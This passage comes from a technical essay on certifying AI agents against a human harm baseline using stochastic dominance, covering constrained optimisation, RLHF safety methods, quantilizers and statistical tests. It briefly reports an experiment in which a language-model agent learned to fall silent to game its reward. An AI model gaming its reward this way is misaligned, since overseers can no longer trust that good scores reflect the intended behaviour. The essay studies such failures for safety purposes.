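At the remaining threshold, 1,000, every figure is zero. The developer can therefore send up to two thirds of the tasks to agent C, which fails the second-order test on its own.

For first-order dominance the exceedance counts average in the same way:

| Harm of at least | Tasks in the mixture | Human limit | Condition on w |
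|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 930 − 795w | 1,250 | always holds |
| 10 | 330 − 295w | 250 | w ≥ 80/295, about 0.27 |
| 100 | 30 − 15w | 50 | always holds |
| 1,000 | 15w | 10 | w ≤ 2/3 |

Any share between about 0.27 and 2/3 passes, although each agent fails alone. For instance, giving each agent half the tasks produces counts of 532.5, 182.5, 22.5 and 7.5. Agent C causes few harms of size 10, which offsets agent B's excess, and agent B causes no catastrophes, so giving it some of the tasks reduces the number agent C causes.

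The lower limit counts against the first-order rule. A developer who has only these two agents and would prefer to use agent B for everything has to give agent C at least 27% of the tasks to get below the human number of smaller harms. That raises catastrophes from none to about four per 100,000 tasks and total harm from 6,600 to about 8,960. A rule that combines second-order dominance with a first-order limit from size 100 upward would allow the developer to use agent B for everything.

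A regulator may also dislike the upper part of the range, because a firm could use a good agent to get a bad one approved. The firm could reply that the human baseline is also a mixture of careful and careless people. That is a fair answer if the regulator licenses a whole service, but not if customers can choose agent C by name or if a district receives only agent C. The rule should state whether dominance applies to the service or to each agent in it. The random choice between B and C must also be made separately for each task. A single coin toss that assigned a whole year's work to one agent would give the same probabilities per task, but very different chances of a disastrous year.

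### The price that the constraint puts on harm

Suppose agent C earns £1 more per task than agent B. Under the second-order rule, the developer gives C two thirds of the tasks, and only the limit at t = 100 prevents a larger share. In optimisation theory, each constraint has a multiplier, which is the usefulness gained for each unit the regulator relaxes the limit. The multiplier is zero if the limit has slack. Switching 100,000 tasks from B to C earns £100,000 more and adds 13,500 units of excess over 100, so the multiplier at that threshold is 100,000/13,500, or £7.41 per unit.

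Writing λ_j for the multiplier at threshold y_j and subtracting the priced constraints from usefulness gives

f(z) − E[d(X(z))] + E[d(Y)], where d(h) = Σ_j λ_j · (h − y_j)⁺.

The function d is convex and never falls as harm grows, so it is the disutility function of one of the evaluators who define second-order dominance. For gains, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed that the multipliers form a concave, nondecreasing utility function. Under suitable conditions, the best design that complies with the rule is therefore also a best design for an evaluator who values usefulness minus d. Solving the optimisation problem determines d, so nobody has to choose the weights beforehand.

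In the example, the evaluator ignores harm up to 100 and charges £7.41 for each further unit, so a catastrophe of size 1,000 costs £6,667. Agent C's fifteen catastrophes therefore cost £100,000, which exactly cancels its advantage over agent B. Every share w is equally good at this price, so the developer also needs the constraint to choose w.

If preventing a catastrophe is worth more than £6,667, the developer is causing catastrophes that bring too little benefit to justify them, even though it complies with the rule. At w = 2/3 the service causes ten catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, as many as people do, whereas agent B would have caused none. A developer that maximises usefulness will cause as much harm as the rule permits if doing so brings any profit. With a safety factor of 2, agent C's share could be at most 22%. The limit on total harm would then be the tightest, at a price of £11.49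 per unit of harm of any size.

*Semi-infinite probabilistic optimization* (2004) shows that the multipliers of first-order constraints form a different kind of evaluator, a utility function that rises in steps. For harms, this means a fixed charge for reaching each level and nothing more until the next. In the example, the charge for reaching 1,000 is again £6,667.

Developers can also write the second-order rule as a limit on the CVaR at every level. *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) proves for gains that the multipliers then depend on an outcome's rank among all outcomes. In terms of harm, the evaluator gives more weight to the worst 50 tasks than to the next 50, regardless of how large the harms are.

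### Systems that make a series of decisions

An agent that repairs code or drives a car makes a series of decisions, each affecting the situation it faces next. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(j | s, a) of moving to state j after action a in state s. Haskell and Jain (2012) add a dominance constraint to this model in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*. They state their results for gains and note that the version for costs follows immediately.

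Their decision variable x(s, a) is the long-run share of steps at which the system is in state s and takes action a. If r(s, a) is the usefulness of such a step and c(s, a) its harm, the problem with finitely many states and actions is to maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) subject to

Σ_a x(j, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(j | s, a) · x(s, a), for every state j;

Σ x(s, a) = 1 and x(s, a) ≥ 0;

Σ x(s, a) · (c(s, a) − t)⁺ ≤ E[(Y − t)⁺], for every human harm size t.

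The first condition makes the share of steps spent in each state equal to the rate at which the system enters it. The harm of each combination of state and action is a fixed number, so the last condition is linear in x and needs no auxiliary variables. A first-order version, which adds up x(s, a) over all combinations with harm of at least h, is also linear. In the solution, dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of choosing action a there, so the optimal policy may have to randomise.

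Choosing between agents B and C is the simplest case, with one state and two actions. A system that can tell tasks apart does better than one that assigns them at random. Suppose all of C's catastrophes happen in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, such as those involving deleting data, and B's harms are spread evenly. If B takes that tenth and C takes the rest, the service causes no catastrophes and at most 53 harms of size 10 or more per 100,000 tasks. It passes the first-order test with C doing 90% of the work, whereas random assignment allowed C to do only two thirds.

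Duality also applies here. The optimal policy solves the ordinary dynamic programming equation, which balances immediate reward against the value of the next state, with r(s, a) replaced by r(s, a) − d(c(s, a)). In the earlier theory, the usual proof of duality for nonlinear constraints relies on the Slater condition, which requires a design that meets every limit with room to spare. No design can do so where the human expected excess is already zero. Haskell and Jain avoid this problem. Linear programs with finitely many constraints do not need the condition.

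*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also relies on randomising, in this case to handle limits on the probability of failure. Choosing between two policies at random averages both their costs and their risks, so the lowest achievable cost is a convex function of the permitted risk. Duality therefore holds even if no single policy attains that cost.

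Haskell and Jain's constraint compares harm per step, which is its main weakness for a rule about tasks. An agent that did 1 unit of harm at each of 1,000 steps would look much safer than one that did 1,000 units in a single step, though the total harm is the same. A developer can correct this by including the task's harm so far in the state and counting the total only at the final step. The constraint then compares the expected excess at final steps with the human figure multiplied by the share of steps that are final. Both sides are still linear in x, but the number of states may become enormous.

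For large problems, Haskell and Jain suggest approximating the dual program with a limited set of functions and enforcing only a random sample of its constraints. With 50 adjustable coefficients, about 144,000 sampled combinations of state and action are enough to be 99% sure that any solution breaks at most 1% of the dual's constraints, weighted by how likely each is to be sampled. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy satisfies 99% of the limits on harm, because the dual's constraints concern the value of actions. Haskell and Jain also note that the transition probabilities are unknown in practice and that a system would have to learn them as it operates.

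### Learning from samples

Dai and colleagues designed their method, light-SD, for problems too large for the linear program. In each round, it draws a batch of simulated outcomes and a batch from the benchmark, then finds the thresholds at which the current design violates the constraint. It then adjusts the design to increase usefulness and reduce the violations at those thresholds. Its memory use grows in proportion to the batch size, while the linear program's grows with the square of the batch size.

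On the eight-asset problem, light-SD found the second-order optimum. With a first-order constraint, it came within 0.19% of the best return but violated the constraint at 5.37% of thresholds. Substituting a second-order constraint led to violations of the first-order one at 26.27% of thresholds. In tests with up to 100 stocks, light-SD had almost no violations in most runs, while older methods, limited to at most 512 samples, sometimes earned more by violating the constraint more often. The measure is the share of thresholds with violations, so it doesn't reflect how large the violations are or where they occur. For harms, violations at 5% of thresholds would be unacceptable if they were all in the catastrophic range.

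Light-SD can also choose a design that breaks a safety rule because, to make learning manageable, it uses weights on the thresholds that add up to one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxes the original problem. In the example with B and C, the necessary multiplier was 7.41. If the developer measured usefulness in pounds and kept the total weight at one, the method would send every task to agent C, because £1 per task outweighs a breach of 0.045 units. Measuring usefulness in tens of pounds would reduce the necessary multiplier to 0.74 and solve the problem. But developers seldom know the multiplier in advance, so they should check the final design against the original constraint.

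Later work extends these methods. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) presents what it calls the first practical algorithm for finding a solution that is optimal in terms of stochastic dominance when learning under uncertainty. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) softens the constraint. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) uses a special algorithm and a neural network for objectives that are not concave, where a local improvement may lead away from the best solution. Chittepu and colleagues add a first-order dominance term to the training of language models, with another model's cost distribution as the reference.

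All these methods push a design towards the limit, where small errors matter most. At w = 2/3, the service has exactly ten catastrophes per 100,000 tasks if agent C's true rate is fifteen, but 10.7 if it is sixteen. A developer should therefore optimise against a limit stricter than the legal one and test the result on scenarios the optimiser has not used.

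## Training language-model agents against a reference distribution

A developer can set a robot's top speed directly, but usually has to train a language model to change how it behaves. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Several methods add a measure of harm to this process, and they differ in how much of the harm distribution they control.

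### Why a limit on expected cost permits a bad tail

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It maximises the average reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, subject to the average cost staying below a limit τ. Training alternates between adjusting the language model and adjusting a multiplier λ, which sets the weight on cost and rises while a moving average of the cost is above the limit.

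*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from judgements about which of two answers is safer, and from labels that push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Because costs can be negative, very safe answers can cancel out harmful ones in the average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to expected-cost limits in general in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. For example, if 99% of answers have a cost of −10 and 1% have a cost of 900, the average is −0.9, and the model meets a limit of zero.

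*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost. This guards against underestimating the average from a limited sample and gives rare, large costs more weight during training, but the guarantee still applies only to the average cost.

### How RAD compares two cost distributions

The method of Chittepu and colleagues, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the expected-cost limit with a comparison at every quantile. Write X for the cost of the trained model's answer to a random prompt and Y for the cost of the reference model's answer. The total of the favourable gaps, where the trained model is cheaper, is

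F = ∫ (Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p))⁺ dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

RAD maximises reward while keeping F at or above a constant κ. To estimate F, the developer samples answers from the trained model and the reference model, scores them with the cost model, and compares the two sets of scores in sorted order. Suppose four answers from the trained model score 1, 2, 5 and 40, and four from the reference score 3, 4, 9 and 30. Subtracting the trained model's scores from the reference's gives 2, 2, 4 and −10. The −10 counts as zero, so F is the average of 2, 2, 4 and 0, which is 2.

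Training also requires calculating how F responds to small changes in the model. Chittepu and colleagues use the fact that F is the solution to an optimal-transport problem, which is to pair the trained model's answers with the reference's so as to minimise the average of (y − x)⁺. Pairing them in sorted order achieves the minimum, but the best pairing can change abruptly when the values of (y − x)⁺ change slightly. RAD therefore allows each answer's weight to be split among several partners and adds a small entropy bonus for spreading the weight out, so that the result changes smoothly with those values. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard procedure, finds this result by starting from a table of weights exp(−(y − x)⁺/χ), where χ is the smoothing strength, and alternately rescaling the rows and columns until every answer has its correct total weight.

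The last step turns this into a training signal. For each quantile of the trained model's costs, the developer calculates how much F would grow if that quantile fell. Each sampled answer then receives a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, and training makes answers with a high reward plus bonus more likely. The exact formula would divide each bonus by the density of costs at that quantile, but RAD omits this density because it is unknown. Since costs are sparse in the tail, the highest quantiles have less influence than they would under the exact formula.

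A developer who cares most about the tail can multiply each gap by a weight w(p). Equal weights give average cost, equal weights on only the top tenth give CVaR at 90%, and weights such as 2p or 3p² rise gradually towards the worst cases. A weighted average of quantiles is called a spectral risk measure if its weights never fall as p rises. A RAD training run uses only one of these measures, but second-order dominance requires the trained model to be no worse on all of them, because each is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

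### What the experiment found

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions and used the result as the reference. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmfulness, and set κ at 10. The reference's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

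They then tested the models in two ways. On BeaverTails prompts, the cost model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' answers was less harmful. The table gives means and standard deviations across the seeds:

| Weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench: beats Safe RLHF | HarmBench: loses to Safe RLHF |
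|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| Single quantile (90%) | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR (90%) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

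Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, and the reference did so 55% of the time. CVaR weighting clearly improved on this test, with almost no variation between seeds. Uniform weighting showed no clear improvement. It fell one point short, a small difference given a standard deviation of five points. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weightings had the most convincing leads over Safe RLHF, while CVaR's lead of under four points could easily be due to chance. All the RAD models beat the reference there, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons, but Safe RLHF also won 68%.

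Neither test measures how severe the worst answers are. The share of safe answers counts a rude remark the same as instructions for a weapon if the cost model puts both above its threshold. Whether learned costs measure real harm is a question for the applications. When Chittepu and colleagues compared the models' costs directly, the CVaR-weighted model had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so it does not second-order dominate Safe RLHF. Its answers also won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF's.

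### What the constraint guarantees

RAD requires enough favourable gaps but sets no limit on unfavourable ones. Suppose the reference's answers always have a cost of 20, while the trained model's answers have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. The favourable total is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above the experiment's minimum of 10, yet the trained model's worst answers have 50 times the cost of the reference's.

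If those answers cost 3,000 instead, F is still 19.8, but the average cost is 30. A limit on expected cost set at the reference's average would reject this model, so RAD's constraint is weaker here than the one it replaces. Weighting the tail doesn't fix this. With CVaR weighting at 90% and bad answers that cost 1,000, the favourable total is 18, so the model still passes even though CVaR rises from 20 to 100.

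The training signal has the same weakness. In this example, answers with costs of 21 and 1,000 both receive no bonus. Training discourages both relative to answers with zero cost, but it discourages the catastrophic answer no more than the one barely worse than the reference. Once F exceeds κ, the multiplier also starts to fall, which weakens the whole safety bonus.

Chittepu and colleagues state the missing condition themselves. The weighted cost falls by exactly F − U, where U is the total of the unfavourable gaps:

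U = ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))⁺ dp.

The guaranteed improvement of κ therefore holds when these "reverse violations" vanish. The paper reports that U typically approaches zero near the end of training. But its results give only the difference F − U, which for uniform weights is the difference in average cost, so a large F could hide a substantial U.

To enforce first-order dominance, the constraint should be U = 0. The same optimal-transport method can calculate U with x and y swapped. U equals V, the area that measures violations in almost dominance, and F + U equals the total area T, so a developer could allow a small violation by requiring U ≤ ε(F + U). In the example, U is 9.8, or 33% of the total, so a rule with ε = 10% would reject the model. For second-order dominance, the constraint should keep the model's CVaR no higher than the reference's at every level.

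A developer who also wants a definite improvement can keep the requirement that F ≥ κ alongside either condition. Even then, training controls only the harms that appear in its samples. A batch of 500 answers has about a 5% chance of containing an event that occurs in one in 10,000 answers.

The reference would also have to change, because dominance over a small model that gives safe answers 55% of the time doesn't show how the trained model compares with people. In principle, replacing the model with people is simple, because RAD's constraint uses only the costs of the reference's answers, not the probabilities it assigns to them. A developer could have people answer the same prompts, or do the same tasks, and use the costs of their work as Y. The penalty for drifting would still need a reference model.

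### Other ways to train for the tail

Liu and colleagues train one model to work at many levels of risk aversion. The user chooses a fraction α, and the model has learned to do well on the lowest-reward fraction α of its answers. A small network converts α into adjustments to the model's parameters. This method controlled risk more reliably than describing α in the prompt.

Training a model at many levels of CVaR does not guarantee second-order dominance, because each setting of α produces different behaviour and no single setting has to do well at every level. The method also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If 1% of prompts always produce a catastrophic answer, they have a weight of only 1% in the objective, whatever the level of α. If users can choose α after release, a regulator has to test the most permissive setting available to users. The same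 applies to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference distribution that the developer specifies in advance. It sets how often an episode may have zero cost, how often it may reach the cost limit, and how costs should be distributed in between. Training optimizes for reward while an upper bound on risk, based on how far actual costs depart from this reference, stays within budget. Otherwise, it optimizes only for lower costs. In simulated control tasks, this made violations during training rarer and less severe.

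A regulator could base such a reference on human records, which makes the approach attractive for a dominance rule. However, SteinGate treats any harm above the limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 100 in the running example, agent C would have 15 cases at the limit and agent B would have 30, so C would look safer even though it had 15 catastrophes and B had none. Anyone adapting the method would need to preserve the differences in size among harms above the limit.

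### Capping harm at a multiple of the human rate

Another approach starts from what people do and doesn't measure harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their expected usefulness, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely the person is to take it. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%.

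A quantilizer is safer than an agent that simply chooses the most useful action, because it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the person does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If an action has the same consequences whoever takes it, the agent also reaches any given level of harm at most 1/q times as often as people do. This is a safety factor of q, which is less than 1 and so allows more harm than people cause. In the running example, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause up to 100 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, compared with ten for people. It would cause that many if all ten human catastrophes came from actions in the most useful-looking tenth, such as skipping a backup to save time.

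Even a mild cap is much weaker than dominance. With q = 2/3, an agent may cause each size of harm up to 1.5 times as often as people do. Agent B, with 300 harms of size 10 to the human 200, and agent C, with fifteen catastrophes to the human ten, are both exactly at this limit. Both therefore satisfy the cap, but only B satisfies second-order dominance. The cap alone ensures dominance only when q = 1, which means copying people without selecting better actions.

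The cap also compounds with each decision in a task. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.5, could follow a harmful sequence 1,024 times as often as a person would. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Ranking whole ways of doing the task, instead of single actions, keeps the cap at 1/q for the whole task.

The case for quantilizers is strongest when a developer cannot list the harms to avoid. Carey, extending Taylor's proofs, shows that quantilizers have the best guaranteed performance when the stated reward may overestimate an action's true value by any amount but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. In Carey's experiments with three simple games, quantilizers trained on human play did better than agents trained to maximise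 a flawed reward, but a quantilizer substantially outperformed imitation in only one game. These quantilizers were approximations learned from samples, so even the cap was not guaranteed. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Imitating people cautiously

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) obtain a tighter cap by letting the agent ask for help. Their imitator weights many possible models of the person by how well they have predicted the person's choices. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it. When the models' predictions differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

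If the correct model is among the leaders, the imitator is no more likely than the person to choose any given action. When the imitator asks for help, the person's own choices add slightly to that action's overall probability. If the chance of asking is θ, any action occurs at most 1 + θ times as often as it would with the person alone. For tasks with a single decision and θ at 2%, that means at most 10.2 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, compared with 10 for the person alone. This is nearly dominance, but over 100 decisions the multiple could reach 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7. The chance of asking falls with experience, however. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps.

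The paper also proves a bound for whole histories, under which events that are extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. The bound is too loose for certification. For a single step with two possible actions, half the initial weight on the correct model, and a cut-off for leading models of α = 0.01, the bound is useful only for events whose probability with the person in charge is below about 10⁻²¹⁴. Longer histories make it looser. The bound also doesn't account for the chance, up to 2% in this case, that the correct model drops out of the leading group. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models describes the person exactly, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic.

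The drift penalty in ordinary RLHF also keeps a model close to a reference, but it gives much weaker protection. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/β(y)) over the trained model's answers, where π and β are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to answer y. People in the running example cause a catastrophe in one task in 10,000. Even if β matched their behaviour perfectly, an agent that caused a catastrophe in every task could have a divergence of only log(10,000), or 9.2. To ensure that catastrophes no more than doubled, the divergence per task would have to be limited to about 0.00004.

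Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learned reference makes the problem worse. A model that imitates people must give some probability to actions they would never take, because its data cannot rule those actions out. Training for reward can then make an agent more likely to take them. The agent can therefore stay close to the model even when its divergence from the people the model imitates is infinite.

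Cohen and colleagues tested this with the language model Mixtral, training an agent to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a student's replies sounded. When the divergence over a whole conversation was limited to 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange earned a neutral score. With a limit of 10, it sometimes did the same. At that limit, anything the agent always does must have a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under the reference, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

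Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by measuring the agent's drift from the cautious imitator. If the correct model of the person is among those the imitator ranks highest, the imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an agent with a finite divergence from it cannot do such things either. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

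## Testing dominance before release

An agent built or trained to satisfy a dominance rule may still break it, because simulations and learned harm scores are imperfect. Before release, a regulator has to judge the agent from a limited record of test tasks. The most important statistical choice is whether the developer must prove that the agent is no riskier than the human baseline, or someone else must prove that it is riskier.

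### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data contradict it. For first-order dominance there are two candidates:

- alarm test: P(X ≥ h) ≤ P(Y ≥ h) for every h;
- certification test: P(X ≥ h) ≥ P(Y ≥ h) for at least one h.

Suppose a regulator knows that people cause exactly 10 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, and tests an agent on 10,000 tasks. People would cause one catastrophe on average in that many tasks. At the usual 5% level, an alarm test for catastrophes flags an agent only if it causes four or more. Agent C, which would cause 1.5 on average, passes 93% of the time, and an agent with three times the human rate passes 65% of the time. A certification test on the same 10,000 tasks fails every agent, even one that causes no catastrophes, because people would also cause none in 37% of such trials.

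In *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, Davidson and Duclos (2008) describe the two approaches as complementary. They write that under a null hypothesis of dominance, dominance is "either contradicted or uncontradicted, but cannot be established". Rejecting a null hypothesis of non-dominance leaves dominance as the only possibility.

The choice also changes what a developer gains from testing. The easiest way to get a dangerous agent through an alarm test is to test it as little as possible, whereas more data improves a good agent's chances of passing a certification test. Certification is therefore the right test for release, while alarm tests are more useful afterwards, when the regulator wants to know if something has gone wrong.

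Often the data refute neither hypothesis, for example when the agent looks clearly safer at most levels of harm and about equal at one. The rule should specify what happens then. One option is a limited deployment to gather more data.

### The standard alarm tests

Most of the statistical literature concerns alarm tests. The economist Daniel McFadden proposed the basic one in 1989, according to *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018). For harms, it uses the largest amount by which the agent's observed exceedance curve is above the human one:

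D = √(nm/(n + m)) × max over h of [share of agent tasks with harm ≥ h − share of human tasks with harm ≥ h],

where n and m are the numbers of agent and human tasks. The test is one-sided, so levels at which the agent looks safer don't count. If the two harm distributions were identical and harm varied continuously, D would exceed 1.22 in about 5% of large samples, so the alarm sounds above 1.22.

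McFadden also proposed a second-order version. In *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, Barrett and Donald (2003) extended the approach to any order chosen in advance. For orders beyond the first, they justified cut-offs based on simulation and the bootstrap. The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by chance by redrawing samples from the data. *Cooling Measures and Housing Wealth* (2021), a study of Singapore property prices, sets out the steps. The analyst draws a new sample from each record, with replacement, and recalculates the gap at every level. The analyst then subtracts the gap in the original data, which leaves only the chance variation, and notes the largest value. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of these values that exceed the original statistic.

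Both methods assume that observations are independent. *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2005) gives a test that allows observations to depend on earlier ones and the compared groups to depend on each other. This matters when one fault affects several consecutive tasks, or when people and the agent do the same tasks. The test sets its cut-off by subsampling, which recalculates the statistic on many smaller portions of the data.

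The maximum gap is a poor detector of rare catastrophes. Suppose that agent C and people each do 100,000 tasks, and agent C causes five more catastrophes. The cut-off of 1.22 corresponds to a gap of 547 tasks per 100,000. The bootstrap accounts for most tasks causing no harm and lowers the cut-off to about 61, which is still far too high to detect five extra catastrophes. Almost all of the chance variation in the gap comes from the smallest harms, and it hides the difference in catastrophes.

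Standardising the gap at each level, by dividing it by its standard error, reduces the number of tasks needed for an even chance of an alarm. People and agent C would each need to do about 15 million tasks with the raw gap, but about 500,000 with standardised gaps. An alarm test for severe harms should therefore always standardise the gaps.

### Why certification needs a restricted range

*ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (2024) calls testing the null hypothesis of non-dominance against the alternative of dominance "a highly non-standard question". If harm can take any value, no test can certify dominance over the whole scale. Davidson and Duclos trace the difficulty to the ends of the curves. Every task causes at least zero harm, and none causes more than the worst possible harm, so the agent's and human curves must meet at both ends. A certification test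 requires the agent's curve to be clearly lower at every level tested, which is impossible where the curves meet.

More data does not help an agent pass. Suppose that people and an agent each do n tasks, and a person causes the worst harm recorded. The observed rate of harm that severe is then 1/n for people and zero for the agent. The standard error of the difference is also about 1/n, so the t statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1 for any large n. This is below the 1.645 needed to pass at the 5% level.

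*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) attributes the impossibility to the tails, where a small change can create or destroy dominance. For instance, no realistic test would reveal the once-in-a-billion harm that violated the dominance constraint in the earlier optimisation example.

Davidson and Duclos therefore recommend testing restricted dominance, which covers only a range of levels chosen in advance. They add that a scale with a few fixed sizes can avoid the problem if enough cases fall into the end categories. In the running example, the regulator can test all four levels if "1,000" means "1,000 or more".

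With that top category, the certificate covers only evaluators who regard all harms above 1,000 as equally bad. Davidson and Duclos defend a similar restriction in poverty research, where it is reasonable to say that everyone below a survival income is in desperate need and that their exact incomes no longer matter. The argument is much weaker for harm, since a disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than one that kills ten. A rule therefore still needs the separate limit on harms above the tested range.

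The data can also determine how far the certificate extends. Davidson and Duclos looked for the widest range of poverty lines over which they could show that Britain had less poverty than the United States. At the 5% level, the range was $1,550 to $5,577 with an ordinary test and $1,550 to $5,680 with a bootstrap. A regulator could start at the most severe threshold, work down, and stop at the first failure. With enough data, agent B would earn a certificate for harms of at least 100 and of at least 1,000, but not for harms of at least 10. The starting point has to be fixed in advance, or the developer could start at whichever threshold made the agent look best.

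### Why one bet is not enough

Arnold and colleagues found a further obstacle in 2026 while studying tests that work like bets. The tester starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis on terms that give no expected profit if it is true. Turning £1 into £20 counts as evidence against the null at the 5% level. For example, suppose the null is that an agent causes catastrophes in at least 10 per 100,000 tasks. The stake could grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.0001) after each task without a catastrophe and fall to zero if one occurs. It would reach £20 after 29,956 tasks without a catastrophe.

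Arnold and colleagues prove that no single bet of this kind can be expected to grow in every case of first-order dominance. Agents B and C show why. Neither dominates people, so a valid bet against non-dominance must have no expected profit when either does the task. If a service gives each task to B or C with equal probability, the bet's expected profit is the average of the two, so it cannot be positive either. But that service does dominate people, as the calculations for mixed agents showed.

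To avoid this, a tester can place a separate bet at each severity threshold, over many tasks, and count only the smallest sum. If the scale has finitely many harm sizes and the agent is better than the baseline by at least some gap ε at every threshold, the smallest sum eventually passes any target. Arnold and colleagues also prove that no other valid betting method can make this sum grow appreciably faster in the long run. On a continuous scale, they also restrict the range of harm sizes and require the confidence bands around the agent's and the baseline's curves to be separate throughout that range.

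The minimum gap is a real restriction. Where an agent exactly matches people at some threshold, the sum at that threshold has no tendency to grow, however long the test goes on. (Bets have the further advantage that the tester may check them after every task, which makes them useful for monitoring after release.)

### Testing every threshold

These results lead to a simple certification procedure:

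1. Before the test, fix the severity thresholds, the human baseline, the mix of tasks and the number of tasks.
2. Run the agent on tasks drawn at random from its operating domain, and count how many cause harm at or above each threshold.
3. At each threshold, calculate the probability that people would have caused so few harms. The agent passes that threshold if the probability is at most 5%.
4. Certify the agent only if it passes every threshold.

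The smallest useful test has about 30,000 tasks. If people cause 10 catastrophes per 100,000 tasks, the probability of none in n tasks is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 29,956. The betting example gave the same number because it is the same calculation. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the limits in a test of 30,000 tasks are:

| Harm of at least | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
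|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number for people | 375 | 75 | 15 | 3 |
| Highest number that passes | 342 | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected number for agent A | 153 | 33 | 9 | 3 |
| Expected number for agent B | 279 | 99 | 9 | 0 |

Agent B will almost certainly fail at level 10, as it should under a first-order rule. But it has a 54% chance of failing at level 100, where its true rate is 40% below the human rate. Even an agent that halved the human rate at every level would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a catastrophe. For about an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test of 200,000 tasks, in which it could cause up to 12 catastrophes and still pass.

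The procedure needs no correction for testing four thresholds, because the agent must pass at all of them to be certified. If the agent is at least as risky as people at some threshold, it has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and the requirement to pass at the other thresholds can only make a wrong certificate less likely. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Davidson and Duclos trace its use for dominance to a 1994 paper by Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh.

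Requiring an agent to pass at every threshold makes good agents fail more often. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of four thresholds, its chance of passing all four is only 41% when the results are independent. The actual figure will usually be higher, because a task that causes harm of at least 1,000 also counts at the three lower thresholds. Extra conditions make good agents fail even more often and require more tasks. Requiring first-order dominance separately in five types of neighbourhood takes at least 30,000 tasks in each, or 150,000 in total.

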